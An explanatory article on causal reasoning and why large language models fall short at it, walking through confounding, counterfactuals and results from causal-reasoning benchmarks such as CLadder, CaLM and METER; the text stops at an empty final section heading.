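# Why large language models struggle with causal reasoning despite strong mathematics and coding

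## What is causal reasoning, and how does it differ from mathematics and coding?

Causal reasoning is reasoning about causes and effects. It covers questions such as whether a drug cures a disease, how doubling prices would affect a shop's sales, and whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. Records of which things occur together are not enough to answer these questions, because two things can occur together without either affecting the other. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have built a mathematical theory for answering them, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of its present form.

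Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write programs and solve problems. The strongest now solve research-level problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) describes LLMs as surpassing human performance in mathematics and coding while still struggling with causal reasoning. How large that gap is, and whether it is one gap or several, depends on the kind of causal question being asked.

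### Causal graphs, structural causal models and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The arrows never form a cycle, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly or in what way. A structural causal model (SCM) adds to the graph a rule for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. The background factors represent everything the model leaves out. The model assigns probabilities to their values, and once those values are set, the rules determine all the other variables.

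The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. Meat on the grill cooks according to the flame, from raw at 0 to well done at 3. With the gas connected, the knob at 3 and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done.

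Now suppose someone sets the flame to 1, whatever the knob and the igniter are doing. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside and so cutting it off from its usual causes. Pearl's notation for it is do(X), here do(flame = 1). To work out the effect, we replace the rule for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave every other rule alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. Someone who noticed a low flame on a working grill would correctly conclude that the gas was low too, but someone who had made the flame low would have no reason to think so.

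Randomised trials carry out the same deletion physically. Outside a trial, a patient's education or health insurance may affect whether they take a drug. Assigning the drug by coin flip removes those influences, so the remaining association between drug and outcome is the drug's own effect.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, called the ladder of causation. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the lower two levels with a shop and the top one with a headache.

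Association describes which things tend to occur together. For example, a store can use counts from its sales records to find how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well. This is written P(floss | toothpaste), the probability that a customer buys floss given that we see them buy toothpaste.

Intervention concerns what happens if we act, such as what will happen to floss sales if we double the price of toothpaste. Sales records from times when toothpaste was expensive may mislead us. The price may have been high because toothpaste was scarce everywhere, so customers couldn't go to a cheaper shop, but now they could. The probability of an outcome y when we set a variable to x is written P(y | do(x)).

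A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a given case had something been different. My headache is gone, but would it have gone if I had not taken the aspirin? The probability of a counterfactual is written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), which is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. We cannot observe the answer directly in any experiment, because nobody can both take and not take an aspirin on the same occasion.

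A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but a model that can answer those may not be able to answer counterfactual questions.

### A worked example of confounding

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It can make them correlate even if neither affects the other, and it can also hide or reverse a real effect. In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, the chance of recovery is 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without. Among mild cases, it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.8 without. For 1,000 patients, this gives the following counts.

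| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups of patients, but the bottom row alone would suggest that it does harm, since the treated recover less often overall, 0.58 against 0.72. This happens because the treated include a larger share of severe cases. Four fifths of the treated are severe, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Only a fifth of the untreated are severe, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72.

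Backdoor adjustment corrects for this. It computes the effect of an intervention from observed data by averaging over the confounders, and the weights come from the whole population instead of from the treated or the untreated alone:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(recovery | treatment, z) × P(z)

Here z takes the values severe and mild, each with a weight of one half. If the hospital treated everybody, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If it treated nobody, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points.

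A back-door path is a route between the treatment and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, in this case treatment ← severity → recovery. According to the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, one may adjust for a set of variables only if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing downstream of the treatment.

A change to the example shows why the condition about downstream variables matters. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the hospital records severity a week after the decision to treat, and the treatment itself makes many cases severe. The arrow now runs from treatment to severity. Severity is now part of how the treatment affects patients, so adjusting for it would remove some of the harm we want to measure. If there is no confounder, the bottom row is the correct comparison, and the treatment lowers recovery from 0.72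 to 0.58. The same thousand records therefore support opposite conclusions under the two graphs, and choosing between the graphs requires knowing how the hospital works, because no further analysis of the records could tell them apart.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites early Covid-19 figures in which Italy had a higher overall case fatality rate than China, even though China's rate was higher in every age group.

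The hospital example illustrates a general theorem. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost any SCM the three levels of the ladder stay distinct, meaning that complete information about associations leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete information about interventions leaves some counterfactuals open. "Almost any" means that an SCM drawn at random would be an exception with probability zero. Causal inference is still possible, but it needs assumptions as well as data. A causal graph states those assumptions compactly, and in the hospital example the graph and the table together were enough.

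### A worked counterfactual

Counterfactuals require one more step than interventions because the answer must account for what actually happened. Suppose an alarm (Y) sounds if somebody presses a button (X) or if there is an electrical fault (U), so Y = X or U. The fault is present 30% of the time, independently of whether anyone presses the button. Somebody pressed the button and the alarm sounded. Would it have sounded if nobody had pressed the button?

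1. Infer the background factors from what happened. The button was enough to set off the alarm with or without a fault, so the sound of the alarm is no evidence either way. The chance of a fault is still 0.3.
2. Change the variable. Set X to false and leave the rule for Y as it was.
3. Recompute. With X false, the alarm sounds only if there is a fault, so the chance that it would have sounded anyway is 0.3.

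Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. In this example abduction changes nothing, so skipping it still gives 0.3, but it matters with other evidence. If the alarm had sounded without anyone pressing the button, a fault would be certain. If we had heard the alarm without knowing whether anyone pressed the button, and people press it half the time, the chance of a fault would rise to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. The chance that the alarm would have sounded without a press would rise to the same value.

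Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives an example where leaving out the first step leads to a wrong answer. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, and a separate fair coin decides whether each is present. Striking a match then starts a fire half the time. But if we know there is no fire, match and oxygen cannot both be present. Oxygen is present in only one of the three remaining combinations, so if someone had struck a match, the chance of a fire would have been one third. Pearl then lets a single coin decide both, so that match and oxygen are either both present or both absent. An experimenter who struck matches at random would see no change, since half of them would still start a fire. But the absence of fire now implies the absence of oxygen, so the counterfactual chance drops to zero.

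According to *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, abduction takes the most computation of the three steps because it has to run the SCM in reverse, from outcomes back to background factors.

Bareinboim and colleagues use one invented medical case to illustrate all three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. At the level of association, the drug looks very effective, since 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. At the level of intervention, it does harm, since 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. The counterfactuals explain the discrepancy. Among patients who did not take the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived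 with it, and among those who did not take it and survived, about 90% would have died had they taken it. The doctors were choosing their patients well, and treating everybody would have lost the benefit of that selection.

### Causal knowledge, formal inference and judgement about real data

Discussions of whether LLMs "can reason causally" often run together three abilities that a person or a machine might have separately.

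Causal knowledge means knowing particular facts about causes, such as that smoking causes cancer. A system can learn such facts by reading but may still be unable to use them. Astorga and colleagues point out that someone who knows the laws of motion must still work out where a ball would have landed if it had been pushed harder. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the charge that LLMs are "causal parrots", good at reciting the causal statements in their training text but poor at reasoning with them.

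Formal causal inference means deriving the answer to a causal question from a stated graph and stated probabilities or rules, as in both worked examples above. Test questions for LLMs often use odd or meaningless variables so that causal knowledge cannot help. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) gives an example set in an imaginary world where traffic congestion affects "appearance". The probability of high appearance is 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in the cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. This belongs to the counterfactual level, where *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also places questions about what a treatment would have done to those who received a different one. The solution confirms that congestion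 is a cause of appearance, finds that no adjustment is needed because congestion has no causes in the graph, and subtracts one probability from the other to get 0.3847. The correct answer is "no", since high congestion makes high appearance less likely, but the printed answer key has "yes", apparently because of a mistake about the direction of the subtraction.

Judging causes from real data requires deciding what the causal graph should be and whether the available data can support the conclusion. This includes causal discovery, which means working out the graph from data or from statements about correlations. Software libraries can now do much of the calculation, but Chen and colleagues note that the user must still explain why the data can answer the question, verify the assumptions and interpret the diagnostic checks. In the hospital example, this would mean finding out when the staff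 recorded severity and whether income or age also affected who got treated.

Researchers divide the field in various ways. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, sorts causal reasoning tests into causal discovery, causal inference and additional tasks. A single score for "causal reasoning" may therefore average over quite different skills.

### Why weakness in formal inference would be puzzling

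Judging causes from real data often requires premises that the question doesn't supply, whereas a mathematical problem states its premises. An excellent mathematician who knew nothing about hospitals could not say which of the two graphs fitted the table of patients. If LLMs were weak only at judging causes from real data, their strength in mathematics would hardly be relevant.

Formal causal inference, however, is a kind of mathematics. Backdoor adjustment is a weighted average, and the alarm problem takes a few lines of logic and elementary probability. Formal causal inference is also close to programming. Astorga and colleagues write SCMs as Python programs, in which each rule is a piece of code. An intervention replaces one piece of code with a fixed value, and running the altered program gives the result. A system that proves theorems and maintains large programs should be able to do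 formal causal inference, and if it fails, the reason must be something other than the difficulty of the calculations.

Training, which usually has several stages, may help explain why models are better at mathematics and coding than at causal reasoning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and so acquires language, facts and habits of argument together. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it tries problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its answer, which makes it more likely to use the successful methods again. RLVR suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. It suits questions built from a known structural causal model (SCM) equally well, since a program can compute the answer, but causal questions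 about the real world often have no answer key.

Astorga and colleagues offer two further reasons why a model might fail even when given all the rules. First, in a system with many variables, the model has to trace the effect of a change through a long chain of mechanisms, and a mistake anywhere spoils the result. Second, a mechanism described in a long paragraph is harder to extract and combine with others than the same mechanism written as code. Both reasons are plausible, but a single mistake can also spoil a long proof or a large program, and mathematical word problems also have to be translated out of prose. Neither reason by itself explains why causal questions should be harder for LLMs than other questions of the same length and form.

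## What do models get wrong when a causal question is put to them in words?

Tests of causal reasoning in LLMs usually give a model a short text with a question and compare its answer with an answer key. Some, such as CounterBench and CLadder, are exercises in formal causal inference. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) derives CLadder's 10,000 questions from causal graphs. Other tests use news stories, medical reports or imagined histories. Models make many mistakes on both kinds. But a model can fail a causal question because it misread the text or made an arithmetic error, so a low score is evidence of weak causal reasoning only if the mistakes are causal.

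### Inferring causes from correlations

Corr2Cause is an early test of whether models can tell when correlations justify a causal conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three variables. A and C each correlate with B but are independent of each other, and nothing outside the three affects them. Can we infer that A causes B?

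We can infer that A causes B. C is independent of A, so it cannot explain why A correlates with B, and one of those two must directly cause the other. By the same argument, either C directly causes B or B directly causes C. Suppose that B caused A. If B also caused C, then A and C would correlate because they shared a cause. If C caused B, they would correlate because C would affect A through B. They don't correlate, so A must cause B. This argument assumes that separate effects never cancel out exactly. If we knew only that A correlates with B, we couldn't infer that A causes B, because B might cause A.

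Jin and colleagues wrote a program that listed the possible graphs with two to six variables, derived the correlations each would produce, and turned them into about 208,000 questions. A causal claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the stated correlations. With six variables, the list of correlations usually runs to several hundred words, so the task also requires keeping track of many details.

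They tested 17 models, including GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Only about 15% of the claims were valid, so a model that rejected everything would have been right about 85% of the time. They therefore scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few of the others. GPT-4 scored 29. An older model, GPT-3 Curie, scored 26 by accepting every claim. The best score was 33, from BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4's results imply that it accepted about 35% of the claims and that only a fifth of those it accepted were valid, so it inferred causation far too readily.

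Models trained on the task do well on similar questions but much worse when the wording or the variable names change. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a set of models on the questions, and the best of them, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 of 95 on new questions of the same form. They then altered the test questions in ways that left the answers unchanged. Rewording the causal claims lowered this model's score to 55. Reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, lowered it to 68, and GPT2-Large fell from 94 to 32. Knowledge of the rules of inference would have carried over to the new letters, so the models must have learned something else as well. One possible shortcut is alphabetical order, because the program drew arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. The renaming also affected some kinds of claim more than others. RoBERTa-Large MNLI still scored 75 on claims that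 one variable directly causes another, but only 45 on claims that it does so through another variable.

### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Corr2Cause tests a single skill. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a much broader test, CaLM, with 126,334 questions in English and Chinese. They tested 28 models with nine prompt styles, some of which included worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, performed best.

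The questions range from reading a causal graph to calculating the probability of a counterfactual. One kind concerns necessity, which is whether an outcome that occurred could still have occurred without the treatment. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks.

| Task | Average over all prompts | With the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal relations in an abstract graph | 88.3% | 92.6% |
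| Choosing the variables for backdoor adjustment | 71.6% | 75.1% |
| Judging whether observed data can determine an effect | below 50% | 59.0% |
| Calculating the average effect of a treatment | 54.8% | 92.8% |
| Calculating the effect on those who received the treatment | 40.9% | 89.9% |
| Calculating the probability of necessity | 14.5% | 50.2% |

The best prompts for the three calculations contained solutions with every step written out. With such a prompt, GPT-4 got about nine in ten of the treatment effects right. No style of prompt helped much with choosing adjustment variables or judging whether any adjustment would work. In the hospital example, choosing the variables means recognizing that severity belongs in the weighted average, which is a separate task from computing it. The comparison is rough because some tasks require a number and others a choice between options, but it suggests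 that GPT-4 had more trouble deciding which calculation to do than doing it. The exception was the probability of necessity, where GPT-4 got half of the answers wrong even when the prompt included written-out solutions.

Many other failures in CaLM had little to do with causal reasoning. Of the 28 models, 26 tended to give the same answer to different questions. When a prompt cast doubt on their earlier answer, models were more likely to change a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. They also did better in English than in Chinese on nearly 90% of the task types, although the causal problems were the same.

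### Separating recall from reasoning

A model can answer a causal question about familiar events from causal knowledge alone. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by using news the models could not have read. They collected BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after their four models' training data ended, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into CausalProbe-2024, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects.

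The strongest of the four models, Claude 3 Opus, scored 99% on COPA, a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions whose text dates from before 2011. It scored 76% on the easier news questions and 69% on the harder ones, which include invented causes and effects among the options. Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training and seldom derive anything new. In one example, they asked a model what would follow from developing railway stations as social hubs. It answered that public transport would become more accessible, an answer they call clearly irrelevant.

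Novelty probably does not explain all of this large drop. The easier and harder questions come from the same articles, so novelty cannot account for the seven-point gap between them. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet, a fairly new set of questions written by ChatGPT, than on the older e-CARE, the opposite of what one would expect if they were relying on familiar text. The answer about railway stations also seems more like a dull guess than an irrelevant one. In another version of the test, where questions could have several correct answers, Claude often missed some of them but avoided every wrong option about 85% of the time, so it rarely asserted a false cause.

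*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) takes a different approach to shortcuts, using pairs of questions about the same events that have opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test. A model that has learned only to answer "no" to questions about umbrellas and traffic will therefore get the partner wrong. In other pairs the direct question has the answer "yes", as with the one about typing practice and typing speed, so a model can't rely on the form of the question either.

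The paper tested only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Without training, the model answered 53% of the questions about common causes correctly. Training on answers alone left it at 52%, while training on answers preceded by a short causal argument raised it to 89%. The same training helped much less with chains, in which one event affects another through a third, and accuracy on these reached only 69%. The paper attributes the failure of answer-only training to the model matching topics. But 52% looks more like guessing, because every test question had a partner in the training data with the opposite answer, and a model that only matched topics would have scored close to zero.

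When Wang and colleagues inserted irrelevant text before the argument, even the model trained with causal arguments became less accurate on CausalFlip, by an average of 16 percentage points. The questions also do not state a causal graph, so answering them requires knowing already that umbrella sales do not block roads. CausalFlip therefore tests causal knowledge together with the ability to apply it, whereas knowledge of particular causes does not help on Corr2Cause.

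### Interventions and counterfactuals in ordinary text

Most tests use different texts for different kinds of question, so it is hard to tell whether counterfactuals are difficult in themselves or merely come with harder passages. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking three questions about each of 4,145 passages. One passage describes a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the damage to the heart muscle grew. Doctors have a standard procedure for reopening such arteries. The questions are as follows.

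- Discovery: what caused the shortage of blood to the heart?
- Intervention: what should we expect if doctors perform the procedure?
- Counterfactual: would there have been less damage if staff had found the blockage at the first screening?

Discovery here replaces association on the ladder of causation. It means finding a cause or an effect that the passage states or implies, which is much easier than causal discovery from data.

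Each question has five options, and the wrong ones fall into four categories. Some are true but irrelevant, some contradict the passage or the question, some swap cause and effect, and some add information that the passage does not support, such as a promise, with no basis in the heart patient's report, that the procedure will cut mortality by half. The wrong option a model chooses therefore shows what kind of mistake it made. In the table, the figure for each kind of mistake is its share of Gemini 3 Pro's errors multiplied by the model's overall error rate. All the model results are for questions asked without worked examples.

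| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5: correct | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: correct | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: true but irrelevant | 3.8% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: unsupported | 1.5% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: contradictory | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: cause and effect swapped | 0.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

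The models nearly match people at discovery but fall well behind on counterfactuals. The passages are the same at every level, so harder reading material cannot explain the decline. But the answer to a discovery question is an event from the passage, while the other answers have to be inferred, so some of the decline may reflect a general difficulty with inferring what a text doesn't state. People had to make the same inferences and lost only five points, which suggests that the questions are fair, although the human figures come from only five students, who answered 100 of the items.

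Li and colleagues attribute mistakes about discovery mainly to distraction, and mistakes about interventions and counterfactuals to answers that aren't faithful to the passage. The table fits the second explanation, since unsupported answers are nearly eight times as common for counterfactuals as for discovery. But distraction also becomes more common, even though it makes up a smaller share of all mistakes. Swapping cause and effect, the most obviously causal of the four mistakes, stays below 3% throughout.

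Increasing model size stopped improving scores on discovery much sooner than on the harder levels. In the Qwen3 family, discovery scores rose from 64% at 0.6 billion parameters to 87% at 4 billion, but the 32-billion model did no better. On counterfactuals, the 4-billion model scored 43% and the 32-billion model 61%. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a few examples raised its counterfactual score to 77%. In a separate small experiment, Li and colleagues pointed out the relevant parts of the passage in the prompt, and counterfactual accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Some mistakes therefore come from overlooking evidence, but most remain even when the prompt points it out.

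The way the passages were chosen may have made the test harder for models than for people. To keep models from answering from memory, the test includes only pairs of events that GPT-5 and two other models, shown the pair without its passage, classified as having no inherent causal link. Every passage therefore describes a connection that these models did not identify from the events alone, and a model that relies on its general knowledge instead of the passage will tend to answer incorrectly.

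Multiple-choice questions also do not show whether a model can work out the consequences of a change for itself. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, test this with WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions drawn from sources such as Quora and an alternate-history forum. An example is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The questions have no single correct answer, so they grade the explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. Half the mark is the share of those links that the answer states and supports. The other half comes from criteria written for each question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms.

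GPT-5.5 came first among six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four scored between 52 and 56. All six supported their causal links better on scientific and technical questions than on historical and social ones (73% versus 57% for GPT-5.5). In answers scoring below 60, the most common fault was a gap in the causal chain, where the model stated a consequence without the steps leading to it. These gaps appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 61% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Departures from the premise were rarer, at 15% and 30% respectively.

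A mark of 65 on WhatIfBench is harder to interpret than a score on METER. The main results compare the models only with one another, and an expert writing at the same length might also leave out steps that seemed obvious. The grading rewards only what the answer makes explicit, so some of the gaps may be in the writing rather than the reasoning. A link can also be graded as well supported and still be false, because GPT-5.4 checks the links only against the answer. The grades follow human judgement fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. WhatIfBench is good evidence that strong models write incomplete causal explanations, but weaker evidence that they could not complete them if asked.

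### Which of these errors are causal?

A simple test of whether a mistake is about causation is whether someone could make it while reading accurately and calculating correctly. By this test, most of the categories researchers use are not specifically causal. In CaLM, Chen and colleagues distinguish 12 kinds of error. Five concern the form of the answers, such as leaving a question blank or replying in the wrong language. The others include miscalculation, contradiction, vagueness and misunderstanding the problem. Only one of the 12, taking correlation for causation, is causal by definition.

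| Error | Example | Causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking correlation for causation | Inferring that A causes B because they correlate | Yes |
| Choosing the wrong adjustment variables | Adjusting for something that the treatment itself changes | Yes |
| Answering at the wrong level of the ladder | Giving the recovery rate of treated patients when the question is what would happen if everyone were treated | Yes |
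| Swapping cause and effect | Saying that the heart damage blocked the artery | Yes |
| Mistaking a circumstance for a cause | Blaming a car crash on the street where it happened | Partly |
| Departing from the premise | Mentioning phone apps in a world without smartphones | Partly |
| Leaving out steps in a causal chain | Predicting an economic effect without saying how it would come about | Partly |
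| Ignoring or adding to the given text | Promising a fall in mortality that the report does not mention | No |
| Arithmetic slips | Using the right formula and adding wrongly | No |
| Failing when the wording or names change | Losing track when A becomes Z | No |
| Faults in the form of the answer | Giving the same reply to every question | No |

Misreading the type of question is the easiest error to misclassify. In the hospital example, 58% of the treated patients recovered, but 70% would recover if the hospital treated everyone. A model that gave 58% when asked for the second figure might have calculated correctly but confused seeing with doing, which is a clear causal error. It might instead have overlooked the word "everyone", which is a reading error. We cannot tell which happened from the final number alone.

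The crash on a particular street raises a similar problem. METER counts choosing the street as distraction by an irrelevant fact when the passage gives brake failure as the cause. But a large part of causal reasoning is picking out which of several true statements made a difference to the outcome. Departures from the premise are ambiguous in another way. A model that answers from the actual world instead of the premise may be unable to work out the consequences of a change, or it may just have lost track of an instruction, as it might in a task with no causal content.

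Models often fail when non-causal questions are reworded, too. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes models that give different answers to logically equivalent prompts and make mistakes when a problem contains irrelevant information. The fine-tuned models' sharp drop in performance on reworded Corr2Cause questions is strong evidence that they had not learned causal inference, but models trained on another subject might have been just as brittle.

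The clearest evidence of specifically causal errors comes from older models. GPT-4 accepted too many causal claims on Corr2Cause, and in CaLM it often chose the wrong adjustment variables even when given examples. METER and WhatIfBench, which test newer models, contain no adjustment problems, so they could not have shown whether those models make the same mistake. The errors recorded in these tests are mostly unsupported statements, distraction and missing steps.

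Measuring how much of the weakness comes from causal reasoning would require pairing causal questions with non-causal ones of similar length and wording. CaLM allows a crude comparison because one of its tasks, identifying a statistical association, requires no causal judgement. GPT-4 averaged 59% on that task, compared with 72% on a causal task, choosing the variables for backdoor adjustment.

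## Do high scores show that newer models can reason causally?

Newer models do much better than GPT-4 did on CLadder, one of the most widely used tests of formal causal inference. The best result in 2023 was 70%, on questions where guessing would score 50%. By 2026, models that work through a problem before answering regularly score above 90%. Such scores are evidence of causal reasoning only if there is no easier way to get the answers right.

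### How CLadder makes its questions

Jin, Chen and colleagues designed *CLADDER* so that models could not pass it by reciting causal knowledge. Their program builds each question in five steps.

1. Choose a causal graph with three or four variables, each with two possible values.
2. Choose what to ask, such as the overall probability of an outcome, the average effect of a treatment, or how much of an effect passes through a third variable.
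3. Assign the probabilities, derive the formula that answers the question and compute the answer. The formula also determines which probabilities the text has to state.
4. Choose a story. Some stories are sensible, some are odd (smoking affects the shape of people's ears) and some use invented words (zory affects qixy).
5. Turn everything into sentences with templates, ending in a yes/no question.

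In one example, the model must decide whether vaccination increases the likelihood of death. Vulnerability to the disease affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and half the population is vulnerable. Among vulnerable people, 4% of the vaccinated and 7% of the unvaccinated die. Among everyone else, the rates are 1% and 5.8%. The text also gives the overall death rates, which are 5% for vaccinated people and 4.5% for unvaccinated people. Backdoor adjustment gives 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.07) + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.058) = −0.039, so the answer is no. A model that compared only the overall rates would wrongly answer yes.

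The overall rates in this example are impossible. The rate for all vaccinated people must be between 1% and 4%, and the rate for all unvaccinated people between 5.8% and 7%. The answer is still correct, because the adjustment formula doesn't use the overall rates.

In the first experiments, GPT-4 scored 62.0%. A prompt called CausalCoT raised this to 70.4% by telling the model to extract the graph, identify the type of question, write it in symbols, collect the numbers, derive a formula and calculate. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) later used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when it answered directly and 95% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% and 94%.

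In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data built partly from CLadder's own examples. The model scored 95.33% on CLadder, which they describe as an improvement in causal reasoning that surpasses the human score of 94.8%.

### Patterns that give the answers away

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that many CLadder questions have a shortcut. A solver can usually answer questions about the average effect of a treatment without looking at the graph, by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This works almost perfectly even when the text states as many as seven probabilities. It also works for questions about the effect on those who received the treatment.

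The shortcut probably works because a yes/no question asks only for the direction of an effect. In the vaccination example, the vaccine lowers the death rate among both vulnerable and strong people, so comparing death rates within either group gives the right direction. Where there is no confounder, comparing two probabilities is the correct method. Such cases are common in randomly generated questions. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower-level calculation could answer 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions its generator produced before filtering.

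Another pattern appears in CLadder's questions about colliders. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, and looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make those causes correlate even though neither affects the other. Each question describes such a correlation. Whatever the graph and numbers, the answer is always no if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if it is whether one cause does not affect the other.

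To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases like "less likely" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without reasoning.

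Language models can learn the task quickly too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's published questions and answers, with no explanations. The models had scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. Every model scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large one, which Clarke and colleagues consider more typical of learning surface patterns than of learning to reason.

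Commercial models may have learned patterns from CLadder, which has been public since 2023 and has been copied to many online repositories. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. The models have therefore probably been exposed to the benchmark, but this doesn't prove that exposure explains their scores.

Their own results for each type of question suggest that it doesn't explain all of them.

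| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Collider questions | 100% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactuals with exact rules | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Backdoor adjustment (only 74 questions) | 62.2% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
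| All questions | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest that it doesn't rely on the patterns the forest found, because it doesn't do best where the forest does. It gets 30% of the collider questions wrong, although the wording alone gives the answer. On counterfactuals with exact rules, which resemble the alarm problem, it does far better than the forest, which scores no better than chance. Reasoning before answering raises the model's score on these counterfactuals by 21 points. Exposure to CLadder can't easily explain that gain, because the model presumably had the same training with and without reasoning.

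The models may still be using patterns that the forest's features don't capture. The fine-tuned models probably either found such patterns or learned the logic, because if they had only guessed on the counterfactuals with exact rules, they would have needed nearly 99% on everything else to reach 94% overall.

The collider scores are hard to interpret. Mistaking a correlation created by selection for a causal effect would be a real error in causal reasoning. But such a correlation doesn't rule out an effect either, so someone who reads the question literally might answer "no" to both versions of it. Answering this way would score about 50% if the two versions are equally common, and several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 without reasoning, score almost exactly that.

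### What deleting information can show

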